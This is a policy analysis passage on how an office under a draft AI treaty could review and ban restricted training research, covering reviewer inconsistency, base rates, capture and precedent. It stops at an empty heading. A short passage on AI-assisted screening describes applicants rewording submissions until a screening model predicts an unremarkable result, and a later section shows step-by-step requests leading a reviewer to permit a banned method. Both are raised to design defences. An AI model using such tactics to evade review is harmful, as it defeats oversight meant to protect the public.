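Ethics committees can reach opposite verdicts on the same project because of a single unclear point. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent an identical application to twelve British committees, whose members did not know about the exercise. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around blood transfusions. Nine committees approved it and three rejected it. All three objected to enrolling babies unless their parents opted out.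 Two of the twelve committees picked at random would have disagreed 41% of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs).

Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on opt-out consent. One paragraph of guidance might have removed most of the disagreement. The Research Controls division could similarly state how large a cut in training cost counts as "dramatic". Reviewers would still disagree about some projects, but not about what the word means.

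### Judging finished research

Machine-learning conferences provide a harder test, because their reviewers judge research instead of products. The organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading conference in the field, have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, in 2021. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

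Some of this inconsistency is harmless, since a paper near the threshold could reasonably go either way. The 2021 organisers asked the people who recommended decisions to mark the close ones. Counting those as consistent reduces the disagreement to 16%. An AI office could ask its reviewers to do the same and send only the close cases to a second panel. But this would not catch every unreliable verdict, because on 24 papers the two committees disagreed even though each was unanimous.

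Agreement was much worse on rare categories. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, about 3% of the total, and had only three in common. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, and again only three were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not random. Still, the draft treaty would ask reviewers to apply a similarly vague category that covers very few projects.

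Two committees that agree can also both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly if they accepted papers according to the number of references. To gauge accuracy, they checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. The reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers, but not significantly among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure, and nobody designed the scores to predict them. But if the pattern holds for AI rulings, a panel could clear many projects that will come to nothing and would struggle to say which of the promising ones will matter.

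### Foreseeing the result

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether researchers could judge ideas without seeing the results, which NeurIPS reviewers had. Twenty-five researchers in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, read descriptions of pairs of ideas from published papers and predicted which idea in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. They judged 45 pairs in their own specialities, with five people assigned to each pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

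The researchers who did best on each topic were right 60% of the time, but Wen and colleagues picked them after seeing the scores, so that figure overstates their accuracy. The experts also did not agree much with one another. On average they matched the majority of their panel 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time. With only 45 pairs, chosen to be difficult, the true accuracy of such panels could easily be fifteen points higher or lower. It would have to be much higher to justify banning a project based on a panel's judgment.

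Natural scientists had similar trouble predicting results, but they could tell which predictions were likely to be right. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions for *SciPredict* about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many asked for a number or a written answer, so guessing would rarely succeed. Human experts answered about 20% correctly, and fifteen language models answered between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the confidence they reported. AI researchers may be worse than these experts at judging their own predictions, but the result is a good reason to let reviewers answer "cannot tell yet".

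Even a correct forecast of a project's results may not reveal what people will do with them. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and tested it on two translation tasks, reporting better translations and much shorter training times. One reviewer for the NIPS conference, now NeurIPS, praised both (NIPS, 2017). A reviewer could see the gain in efficiency, but the results gave little reason to expect that the design would become the basis of general-purpose AI. By 2024, at an event hosted by NVIDIA, the inventors were agreeing that trillion-parameter transformers should not be used for sums as simple as two plus two.

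Under the draft treaty, a panel might well have treated the transformer as exempt research on translation. A broader rule, applying to any faster way to train models on text, would have covered the transformer, but also the other attempts at the time to speed up translation models, most of which probably had little effect beyond translation.

### Why most bans could be wrong

Restricted projects will probably be a small share of what an office sees, so most of its bans could be wrong even if its reviewers are fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of the 400 requests it receives each year are truly restricted. Its panel catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and the office bans everything the panel flags. It then bans 16 restricted projects and 38 harmless ones, so only about 30% of its bans are right. The other four restricted projects go ahead.

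The general formula is

share of bans that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of requests that are restricted, *s* is the share of restricted projects the panel catches and *f* is the share of harmless projects it wrongly flags. When *b* is small, reducing *f* helps much more than raising *s*. A panel that caught all 20 restricted projects and still wrongly flagged 10% of the others would be right in 34% of its bans. A panel that still caught only 16 but wrongly flagged 5% would be right in 46%.

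Nobody knows what *b* would be. The nearest real figure comes from the Inspector General, who reports that in a sample of 1,195 classification requests processed in 2000, Commerce returned 32, or 2.6%, because they probably belonged on the munitions list. Those exporters had supposedly settled jurisdiction before asking, so the share at an AI office could be higher. The table keeps the panel's skill the same and varies the number of restricted projects.

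| Restricted projects among 400 requests | Right bans | Wrong bans | Share of bans that are right | Restricted projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 39 | 17% | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 38 | 30% | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 30 | 73% | 20 |

The last row shows what an office might see if review boards handled the easy cases first. So local boards would make the national office's bans more reliable and shorten its queue.

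The 80% and 10% are also guesses, and they may be generous. When two committees reviewed the same papers at NeurIPS in 2021, one accepted about 49% of the papers the other accepted and 15% of those the other rejected. If a panel were only that good at recognising restricted projects, it would ban 10 of the 20 and 57 harmless ones, so 15% of its bans would be right. The comparison is loose because the other committee's verdicts may themselves be wrong, but no study has shown that a panel can do better on AI proposals.

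A ban that is right 30% of the time can still be worth making, if harms are weighed as they were for missed deadlines. The office stops 2.4 harmless projects for every restricted one, so its bans are worth making if a restricted method does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless ban. But the 38 teams stopped needlessly would have a real grievance, and a government would find it hard to defend an office whose bans were usually wrong. The office could reduce the damage by treating a flag as a reason to look more closely, but it would then need a way to learn more about the flagged projects.

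### Technical advisers

Hiring advisers who understand the research would mostly help with interpreting the rule, because they can explain what a method does and whether it depends on some peculiarity of, say, brain scans. It would not have helped with the 20 items in the 1999 check that lacked documents, so advisers also need the power to ask for code, data and early results. Many of the people who know most about training frontier models work for the companies that a ban would regulate.

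Advisers would be less useful for predicting results, given how the language researchers did. The office could learn more by asking each adviser for a probability instead of a verdict, and for a rating of how predictable the outcome is. It could then ban a project only when advisers were confident, let work start when they could not tell, and keep a record of who turned out to be right.

A record of the panel's accuracy would build up slowly. If an office sees 20 restricted projects a year and its panel catches 16 of them, the panel's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. The record would also be incomplete, because banned projects are not carried out and nobody learns whether the bans were right. The office could partly fix this by having a monitored facility run a few banned projects each year, but that would be expensive and would mean deliberately doing some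 restricted research.

Checking whether panels agree takes much less work. In England the Health Research Authority coordinates 67 ethics committees and sometimes gives several of them the same project, then compares the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of these exercises in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*. An AI office with 400 requests a year could send a tenth of them to a second panel, as NeurIPS has done, which would add 40 reviews. Where the panels disagreed, the office would learn which words in its rules needed a definition.

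### AI-assisted screening

Language models can already predict the results of AI experiments better than chance, and sometimes better than experts. Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search the literature. It picked the better idea in 64.4% of the 45 pairs that human experts had also judged, and in 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than guessing in that study. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a much smaller model scored 77.1% on a different set of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

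An office needs to predict the size of an improvement, not just which of two ideas is better, because its rules depend on that size. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares, and ran each change. They asked five current models to predict the new scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in the outcomes.

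All five models underestimated large changes. When a change was twice the typical spread of results, Opus 5.5's forecasts averaged about 60% of the actual change. Some of this is ordinary caution, since an unsure forecaster should stay near the middle. But a research ban mainly concerns rare large improvements. An office that flagged only projects whose forecast exceeded the legal limit would miss many that later exceeded it, so it would have to set its screening limit well below the legal one.

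A low screening threshold produces many false alarms, which is acceptable if the screen only decides which requests people read. If a screen passed 95% of restricted projects and 40% of harmless ones to the panel, the panel would read 171 requests instead of 400. With the same skill as before, it would ban about 15 restricted projects and 15 harmless ones, so half its bans would be right instead of 30%. Together, the screen and panel would miss about five restricted projects instead of four. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the screen and the panel make unrelated mistakes. If both overlook the same unfamiliar kind of method, the screen saves reading time but adds little accuracy.

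Applicants could also learn to evade the screen. Mule and colleagues found that their model still worked when they paraphrased the ideas, but a company could run a similar model on its own application and rewrite the text until the model predicted an unremarkable result. The office should therefore screen code and data when they exist, and have staff read a random sample of the requests that the screen would clear.

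Keeping the screen current would be difficult too. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to an older model, GPT-3.5, whose knowledge stopped in 2021, and its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect it lacked both reasoning ability and recent knowledge of AI research. If a ban stopped researchers from publishing results on training methods, the screen would have fewer new examples to learn from.

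The screen could also be dangerous, because a model that can predict which training ideas will work would help anyone trying to build more capable AI. Bansal and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide which experiments automated researchers should run, and Wen and colleagues propose using their system to train other models to generate better ideas. A good enough screen might itself count as restricted research under the draft treaty, and the office would have to guard it as carefully as the applications.

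### Reopening the ruling at set stages

Another remedy is to rule in stages instead of giving a final answer at the start. The office could give every project the two rulings suggested for project A, one on the planned experiments and one on the resulting method, and review it again before publication. A stopping condition depends on the team noticing a particular result, but these reviews would happen whether or not anyone thought something important had occurred.

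The office could then answer "cannot tell yet" in its first ruling on project A. By the second ruling, someone could have measured the saving, and the office would only have to decide whether a one-third saving is "dramatic".

Suppose the second review, which uses measurements, catches 90% of restricted projects and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. If all 400 projects came back, the office would ban about 26, of which 18 would be restricted. These rates are also guesses, but there is good reason to expect the second review to do better than the first, because it relies on measurements instead of forecasts. Every project would have to return, including those the panel thought harmless, because otherwise the four restricted projects it missed at first would never get a second review.

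Reviewing every project twice would overwhelm an office that already struggles to answer 400 requests. Most second reviews could be a short form with a few measured figures, such as the cost of training with and without the method, and staff would read further only if a figure passed a set limit. The form should not ask researchers how important they think the result is. In 2021, NeurIPS authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 26%. They overrated their work, but researchers who could lose a project would have a reason to underrate it.

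Reopening the ruling would have helped less with the transformer. Its efficiency was documented by the time of publication, but the reviewers still saw it as a translation method. The office could have scheduled another review for a year after publication, but by then other laboratories were already building language models on the transformer. The office could not have withdrawn the design, though it could still have restricted the work that built on it.

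## Capture and conflicts of interest

A panel able to judge AI projects well can still give bad rulings if it wants to please somebody. Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of a party it deals with, such as an industry, a single applicant or another part of government. A conflict of interest is narrower and exists when a person deciding a case has a stake in the outcome. A board member with a conflict may still vote fairly, and an office can come to favor its applicants even if nobody in it stands to gain.

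Capture is hard to prove from the decisions alone. An office that clears 95% of requests may be captured, or those requests may be harmless. Better evidence comes from surveys, undercover tests and disputes between agencies, which show how officials and boards reach their decisions.

### When the applicant writes the facts

An office usually rules on the applicant's own description of the project, so an applicant can distort a ruling without help from anyone inside the office. In 2008 and 2009, undercover investigators working for Congress's auditors tried this on ethics boards, which approve medical trials on people. They invented a company, a device to help women heal after surgery, and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence, then sent the same application to three commercial boards (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

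One board approved the trial after minor edits. In its minutes, it described the device as "probably very safe". It also accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the product, which it could have caught by searching the agency's online database. The other two boards rejected the application, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

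None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. The two careful boards stopped the fake study by asking for things a real one would have had, such as the results of earlier animal tests and the surgeon's diagram of the incisions. The investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to forge these documents. An AI office could ask project A's team for its pruning code and the logs of a pilot run. A company that trains frontier models would have the expertise to forge those, so the office should also be able to run the code itself.

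An applicant can also mislead an office without lying, by leaving out facts the office doesn't ask for. When GAO examined Commerce's classifications in 2002, exporters did not have to tell Commerce whether the military had originally developed their item, although that fact could decide whether Commerce had to consult other departments. GAO suggested that Commerce ask for it. Commerce agreed to seek public comment but warned that a broad requirement could cover clearly commercial goods. Similarly, the hospital group in project B could answer every question truthfully without addressing whether its method might work on text, if the form had no question about that.

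### When the institution appoints and pays the board

Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, chaired Virginia Tech's biosafety committee while seeking tenure, which required the approval of senior colleagues. As chair, he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. The experience still convinced him that committees can work with a committed chair and the university's support.

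Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, argues that institutions have good reason to keep strong committees because weak ones lead to trouble. That argument is weaker for AI. A laboratory infection harms a university's own staff and reputation, but a paper that makes general training cheaper brings the university credit while the consequences fall on everyone else.

The best-known evidence on how biosafety committees behave comes from Edward Hammond, a campaigner against biological weapons at the Sunshine Project. In 2004 he asked roughly 400 committees for the minutes of their last two meetings. *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (Field 2005, Chronicle of Higher Education) reports that about 80% of universities replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. Only two-thirds of public universities and 57% of private ones produced minutes that showed anyone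 reviewing research. A biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii later admitted that he had written two sets of minutes from memory to answer the request. Hammond's project rated fewer than 5% of committees adequate on public oversight, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

A committee may have reviewed work that its minutes do not mention. Rockefeller University told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 projects, mostly by e-mail, and NIH said that many universities had misunderstood loosely written rules. Hammond's next survey, in 2006, therefore compared minutes with federal grants. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007) covers 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories. Of the 68 with federal grants that seemed to require such a laboratory, two had minutes showing a review of every such grant, and 27 had minutes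 showing a review of none. Poor records probably explain some of these gaps. But Utah State University gave Hammond a list showing that its committee had approved at least 48 projects before the committee had been organised.

The surveys led to some changes. In May 2004, NIH sent the committees guidance on minutes (Patterson's *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*), and the committees at Rockefeller and Tulane University then began meeting in person. But according to Field, NIH had cut off funds only once in about thirty years, when a professor took a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review. An NIH official told Undark that the agency doesn't audit committees because that isn't its role as a funder. A city councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had objected in 1976 that an agency with an interest in encouraging research would also be policing it.

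An institution can also hire a board. Undark reported that three companies ran more than 1,000 biosafety committees between them in 2022. One charged clients around $6,000 a year, and another aimed to review proposals within six business days. Critics point out that a company with a reputation for rejecting proposals could lose clients. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra, one of the three, responded that pay does not depend on the committee's decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin the reputation that makes its reviews worth buying.

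Kutz's investigators also tested the demand side of this market by setting up a fake ethics board, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it the papers for a new site in a trial of invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The three real boards were ones whose initial paperwork had looked light, so the test of them is weak evidence about the average board, though it does show what an applicant could find by shopping around.

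The market did eventually punish the careless board, but only after a federal undercover operation damaged its reputation. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identifies it as Coast IRB, which announced its closure in April 2009. Coast complained that an "elaborate scheme" had harmed its business, according to Medical Device Daily (2009). If AI companies can use commercial boards, a national office should assign the boards at random and pay them from a flat fee charged to all applicants, so that strict boards don't lose business.

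### When an agency has its own mission

Commerce weighs national security against economic interests when it controls exports, while State puts security and foreign policy first. Guidance from 1996 told Commerce to refer classification requests to State and Defense if an item was designed for military use or derived from something that was. Commerce referred only 40 requests in four years, and the 253 others that seemed to GAO to qualify fell into four groups:

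| What Commerce did with the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| Returned it and told the company to ask State who had jurisdiction | 123 |
| Returned it and told the company that State controlled the item | 89 |
| Classified it, although both departments' lists had a category for such items | 37 |
| Classified it, despite military uses, military origins or unclear jurisdiction | 4 |

Commerce rejected the finding. It said it had issued no classification in the first 212 cases, so it could not have classified those items wrongly. It had reviewed the rest and concluded that all were correct, and it claimed that GAO had counted two of them twice. It argued that its list is more specific than State's, so under an agreement between the departments, an item that meets the technical limits in an entry on that list belongs to Commerce. Taken literally, "derived from" would also cover a Barbie walkie-talkie,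 because Motorola designed the first portable two-way FM radio for the Army in 1940.

GAO replied that it had never called all 253 requests misclassified. It said that some entries in the two lists had identical technical limits or none, and that Commerce had referred similar requests on other occasions. Several companies that Commerce had sent away also never registered with State, though the law required it.

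Commerce is right that 253 is not a count of errors, and the 41 requests it did classify were only a third of 1% of all 12,457. GAO's better argument is that State and Defense might never see a misclassified item, because about two-thirds of Commerce's classifications covered items that need no licence for most destinations. The figures are consistent with a bias towards trade, but also with a shortage of time, since Commerce officials said that more referrals would slow them down. An AI office could have both problems, so its staff should not decide when to consult the people most likely to disagree with them.

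Capture can also push decisions toward restriction. The Defense Department would share the blame if a weapon's technology leaked, but it loses little when a company misses a sale. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that it had a longstanding policy of giving "great deference" to Defense's views on national security. This was one reason State refused to issue initial decisions before Defense replied.

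GAO investigated only mistakes that were too lenient, because it looked for items that Commerce had wrongly released and did not examine whether State's rulings were correct. Commerce objected to this. It added that the 1996 guidance also required State to refer some licence applications to Commerce, and that Commerce had received one informal referral in the six years since. GAO answered that licensing was outside the scope of its study.

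An AI office run by a security agency could make overly strict decisions for years without anyone measuring them. The applicant would know a ban was wrong but might not be allowed to describe the method in public. The agency might also want the method for itself, and a publication ban would help keep it from others.

### Experts and evaluators with a stake

Many of the people best able to judge a new training method work, or recently worked, for companies that a ban would affect. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that a member with a conflict takes no part in the decision. Suppose an AI office has twelve advisers, three from each of four companies. If one company applies for a ruling, its three employees step aside, but the other nine all work for rivals that would gain from a refusal. If a hospital group applies for permission to publish a training method, nobody has to step aside, but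 all twelve advisers have a reason to approve because their companies would get the method free.

Former employees may still own shares in the company or hope to return. Others may have left because they thought the work was dangerous, and could be biased against the company. The office can ask them to disclose shareholdings, but their general outlook is harder to record.

Dividing the work between advisers and staff would help more than recusal. Advisers could give written answers to narrow factual questions, such as whether a method depends on the two halves of a brain scan looking alike. Staff without industry ties would then apply the rule. If the office asked advisers from two companies each question separately, a slanted answer would be easier to spot. Advisers would still learn their competitors' ideas from the applications, so the office should show them only what they need to answer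 the question.

Outside evaluators who test a company's models or audit its research could face the same pressures as commercial ethics boards. Refusing the company's money would not make them fully independent, because the company can decide which models they see, for how long, and whether to invite them back. An AI office that relied on an evaluator's report should find out who chose the evaluator, who could end the arrangement, and whether the evaluator could publish without the company's consent.

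Scher and colleagues suggest placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The auditors would not depend on the organisation for their jobs, but they would rely on its staff to explain what they were looking at, and people who share an office for years tend to give one another the benefit of the doubt. Governments could reduce this risk by rotating the auditors, but that would let more foreign officials see the organisation's methods, which its managers would resist.

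Rivalry between the two governments creates a further conflict of interest. Each would gain if its own agency read the rules loosely. If both agencies did so and neither government objected, the ban would gradually weaken. If the governments distrusted each other, each might block harmless projects in the other's country. The draft treaty's veto would do little to stop the ban from weakening, because a national agency could clear a project without referring it to the division.

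Reviewers from countries without frontier laboratories would have less reason to favour either side. But those countries may have few people who understand frontier training, and both powers could pressure their governments.

### Testing the remedies

NIH already requires two outside members on each biosafety committee, but the evidence suggests that designating members as outsiders does little by itself to ensure their independence. The Sunshine Project found that the "unaffiliated" members at UC Davis included a biosafety officer from UC Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company. Undark reports that companies have invited David Gillum, a former president of the main professional association for biosafety, to serve as a community member.

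The outsiders on an AI board should understand the research, but somebody other than the institution should appoint them. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark observed, a community member with experience in clinical research asked whether a laboratory could keep two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, from mixing, which a layperson might not have thought to ask. Either outsider should be able to send a project to the national office, since two members of five can always be outvoted.

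Boston goes further by requiring an independent committee, convened by the city's health commission, to approve all research in the two highest containment levels. An official at Boston University told Undark that the local rules cause delays and don't necessarily add safety. The commission answered that its laboratory inspections provide assurance that federal oversight cannot. Neither gave figures, so the case for a second, independent board rests mainly on who appoints it.

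A 2009 NIH self-assessment form includes a question about how committees handle members' personal or financial interests. Published minutes make some conflicts visible. Illinois State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that eight of nine members attended one September meeting and that one recused himself from a project. Two others had already left, so only five people remained for the last thirteen minutes. A small AI board could lose its only expert on training methods to a recusal and would then need a substitute from another institution.

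But minutes contain only what a committee chose to write down. Hammond describes memos at AlphaVax, a vaccine company, recording that its committee had "met and reviewed" research when no meeting had taken place. Companies can also leave a voluntary system. After Hammond complained to NIH in 2006 about 40 company committees that withheld their minutes, eight companies produced at least some and 17 withdrew their committees from NIH's register. Undark asked eight New York institutions for minutes in October 2021, and nearly two months passed before any complied. NIH's 2025 rule requiring committees to post their minutes online should remove that delay.

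A second panel can check an agency's decisions by reviewing a random sample of them. If the agency cleared 200 projects in a year and wrongly favoured ten, a panel that read 20 of the files would have about a 66% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. Reading 40 would raise the chance to about 90%. The panel might still not recognise a bad case, since honest reviewers often disagree about research.

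The direction of the disagreements is more informative. When two equally strict panels disagree, each should be the stricter one about half the time. Suppose an AI office sends 40 of its 400 requests to a second panel, and the two disagree about as often as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, which would produce nine or ten disagreements. If the panels were equally strict, the second would be the stricter one in at least nine of ten disagreements only about 1% of the time. Such a result might only mean that the office has a looser standard, but somebody should ask why. The same test would detect an office that leaned toward restriction.

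Having a second panel recheck decisions works only if its members come from elsewhere, because advisers from the same companies would share the first panel's leanings. Under a treaty, American reviewers could reread a random sample of the projects China had cleared, and Chinese reviewers could reread a sample of those the United States had cleared. Each side would expect the other to be too strict, so a third country might have to settle disagreements.

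### Rights for third parties

People outside the office can also expose a bad ruling. After Commerce classified one company's explosive detectors, a competitor told State about the company. The competitor was at a disadvantage because it needed State licences for the same devices and could not meet customers' demands as quickly. State determined that it controlled the detectors, which overrode the effect of Commerce's classification.

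Commerce gave its opinion during State's review and chose not to appeal. It later told GAO that its classification had probably been proper, because the departments had agreed on the entry for such detectors and nobody had changed State's list to match. The competitor complained out of self-interest, but its motive mattered little once State had examined the device. If nobody had complained, State and Defense would have had little chance to notice.

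AI companies would find it harder to watch one another than makers of explosive detectors do, because a company can buy a rival's detector but cannot inspect a rival's unpublished training method. Employees, former employees and co-authors are more likely to know about such a method. They would need a way to ask for a ruling on somebody else's work, which the State Department's form does not easily allow.

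Members of the public who objected to this limit in early 2026 wanted the U.S. State Department to accept their filings even if it later returned them without a ruling. The department pointed out that several officials review each request before returning it without a ruling, and told the objectors to send tips instead. It keeps tips confidential but does not tell senders what it has done about them.

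A tip line is a weak check on capture because a person who sends a tip and hears nothing cannot tell whether officials investigated the case or ignored it to protect a favoured company.

An AI office could let outsiders ask whether a type of method, described in general terms, is restricted. The office would publish its answer without naming a project. Outsiders could also complain about a particular project. The office would then have a fixed time to open a review or record its reasons for declining, and an inspector outside the office could read those reasons.

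Companies would probably try to use complaints against their rivals. A complaint should therefore not stop the work unless the office finds a good reason to stop it, and a knowingly false complaint should carry the same penalty as a false application. The office would tell the complainant whether it had opened a review, even if it kept the rest of the file secret.

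## How rulings become precedent

If the Research Controls division has already cleared a similar training method for a hospital in Toronto, the hospital group in project B will want to know whether that ruling covers its own method. An earlier ruling is a precedent if later decision-makers have to follow it or explain why they don't. With precedents, an office doesn't have to decide the same question twice, and researchers can predict an answer without asking. But one bad ruling can also lead to many more.

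### How customs builds up a body of rulings

An importer who doesn't know the duty on a product can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) before shipping it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative Rulings* defines a ruling as a written statement that applies customs law to a specific set of facts. If the importer wants only general information, CBP may instead send an information letter, which only points to a well-established interpretation. Other importers can learn more from a ruling than from an information letter because they can compare the ruling's facts with their own.

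Under Title 19 of the U.S. Code, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has 90 days to publish a ruling or open it to public inspection. Applicants who want to protect trade secrets must mark them and explain how disclosure would cause harm. CBP also runs CROSS, a searchable online database that links rulings to the ones that modify, revoke or refer to them. CROSS held 174,341 rulings in October 2012, according to the agency's website. An AI office that issued 400 rulings a year would have only 4,000 after a decade, but they would be harder to index because training methods have no standard names. The office could index each method by the step of training it changes, the data it needs and the saving it produces.

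An importer requesting a ruling must disclose whether, as far as they know, any customs office has considered an identical transaction. If they want a particular result, they must cite the authorities that support it. When a question arises about goods already before a local customs office, staff normally follow precedents from headquarters and can refer questions that the precedents don't settle to headquarters. CBP's *Administrative Rulings* (2025) estimates that preparing a request takes 20 hours, five times the State Department's estimate for a jurisdiction request. Looking up earlier rulings probably accounts for some of the difference.

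Officials can depart from a precedent if the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters under the rule. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedent. The division could distinguish the Toronto ruling if Toronto's method worked only on scans and project B's also worked on text, but not merely because project B's hospital was larger.

Once officials have given the same answer many times, they can write it into the rule itself. The State Department learns which munitions list entries need review partly from jurisdiction requests and advisory opinions (Federal Register, 2025). Amending the list then raises new questions. As the department finalised changes in August 2025, it urged exporters to work out which agency now covered their items and to consider a jurisdiction request if in doubt (Export Compliance Daily, *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption*,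 2025).

### Records that are harder to learn from

Exporters can learn less from the State Department's published jurisdiction outcomes, because the federal regulation on these requests does not require officials to publish their reasons. An exporter who finds that two similar cameras got different results may be unable to tell why.

Commerce's BIS offers exporters a directory of companies that have shared their classifications. BIS has not verified these classifications, so an exporter who copies one takes the risk. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Annual Follow-Up Report on Previous Export Control Recommendations* (2001) reports that Commerce had not begun sending State its final decisions on the classification requests that State had reviewed. The Inspector General also wanted a single index to both departments' control lists, which Commerce considered premature.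 An AI office should send each final ruling to every agency it consulted, so that those agencies don't contradict the ruling by accident.

If an experiment is on NIH's list of exempt experiments, the biologist doesn't have to look for old decisions, and her committee doesn't have to compare her project with others. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for medium-sized training runs, in which inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. An AI office could publish a list of methods that anyone may study and write about. It would need to recheck the list regularly, because a harmless method might become powerful when combined with a newer one.

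Research ethics boards rely largely on their members' memory for precedent. Stark (2011), in *Behind Closed Doors*, compares their reasoning to the way lawyers and doctors draw analogies between cases. She observed three American boards and told Inside Higher Ed that members interpret a new study in light of those they have already handled. She also gave 18 boards the same invented proposal, for a test of whether companies screen ex-convicts by race, and got very different responses.

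Stark advises researchers to cite similar studies in their applications. That is good advice for an individual, but the practice would favour large companies if an AI office kept its rulings private. A company with a hundred past applications could cite its own favourable rulings, while a university team on its first application would have none.

*Opening Closed Doors* (2018), which argues for publishing ethics boards' decisions, cites a survey of 32 research organisations. Thirty-one had rules of thumb about paying study participants, but only 12 had written policies. The article also cites a study of American courts in which many unpublished opinions fell short of basic standards, such as giving a rationale. Judges may choose to publish their better-reasoned opinions, so the study is weak evidence that publication improves reasoning. Even so, outsiders can't follow or challenge a precedent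 if the reasons for it aren't stated.

### Five rulings on project B

Suppose project B's engineers need fewer scans because they have the network compare things that should match. They then request five rulings, one after another. The requests and savings below are invented.

| Request | What the network compares | Saving if used to train a general language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The left and right halves of a brain scan | None |
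| 2 | The left and right lungs, kidneys and other paired organs | None |
| 3 | Two scans of the same patient, a year apart | None |
| 4 | A scan and the radiologist's written report on it | 20% |
| 5 | Any two passages of text on the same subject | 55% |

The brain-scan method is exempt on any sensible reading. The method that compares passages of text is a much cheaper way to train general-purpose AI, and the division would presumably ban it. But a series of requests, each close to the one before, could lead from the first method to the second. A reviewer who looks only at the last ruling could reason that lungs are like the halves of a brain, then that two scans of one patient are like two sides of one scan, then that a written report describes the same patient as the scan does. By then the hospital has permission to train on matching text, and the reviewer may see little harm in text from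 other places. Each comparison sounds reasonable, but together they lead the reviewer to permit a method that cuts the cost of training by more than half.

The chance of error also grows along such a chain. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time that two neighbouring requests belong on the same side of the line, the chance that all four comparisons are right is about 66% (0.9⁴).

A note in *Opening Closed Doors* uses Condorcet's jury theorem to explain when agreement among decision-makers is evidence that they are right. Each must be more likely to be right than wrong, and they must decide independently. Officials who follow precedent do not decide independently, so five favourable rulings that each rely on the last may be little better than one as evidence that the methods are safe.

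A stated reason would have interrupted the chain sooner. Suppose the division had cleared the brain-scan method "because it relies on the symmetry of the body". That reason also covers lungs and kidneys, but it doesn't cover scans taken a year apart, so the reviewer has to consider those separately. She might still clear them, since the network can only use pictures of the same patient, and record that as the reason. The new reason doesn't cover the radiologist's reports, which are text, so the reviewer asks for a test on a language model before deciding.

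In this example, the stated reason causes only one unnecessary delay, to the harmless follow-up scans. But a reviewer who gives a slightly broader reason in each ruling could still end up permitting the method for general text, so she should check each new reason against the rule as well as the previous ruling.

A measurable limit is harder to stretch by comparison with earlier rulings. The division could ban any method that saves at least half the computation for a standard language model, measured against a fixed baseline. The request about reports would then pass at 20% and the one about general text would fail at 55%, however similar they were. The draft treaty already sets a measurable limit for training runs, so nobody can argue that a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations is legal because it is close to a legal run of 0.9 × 10²⁴.

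A limit has no effect until somebody runs the test, and it would allow a method that saves 49%. The division would do best to use the reason for a ruling to decide which requests need a test, and the limit to judge the result.

### When a refusal gives the method away

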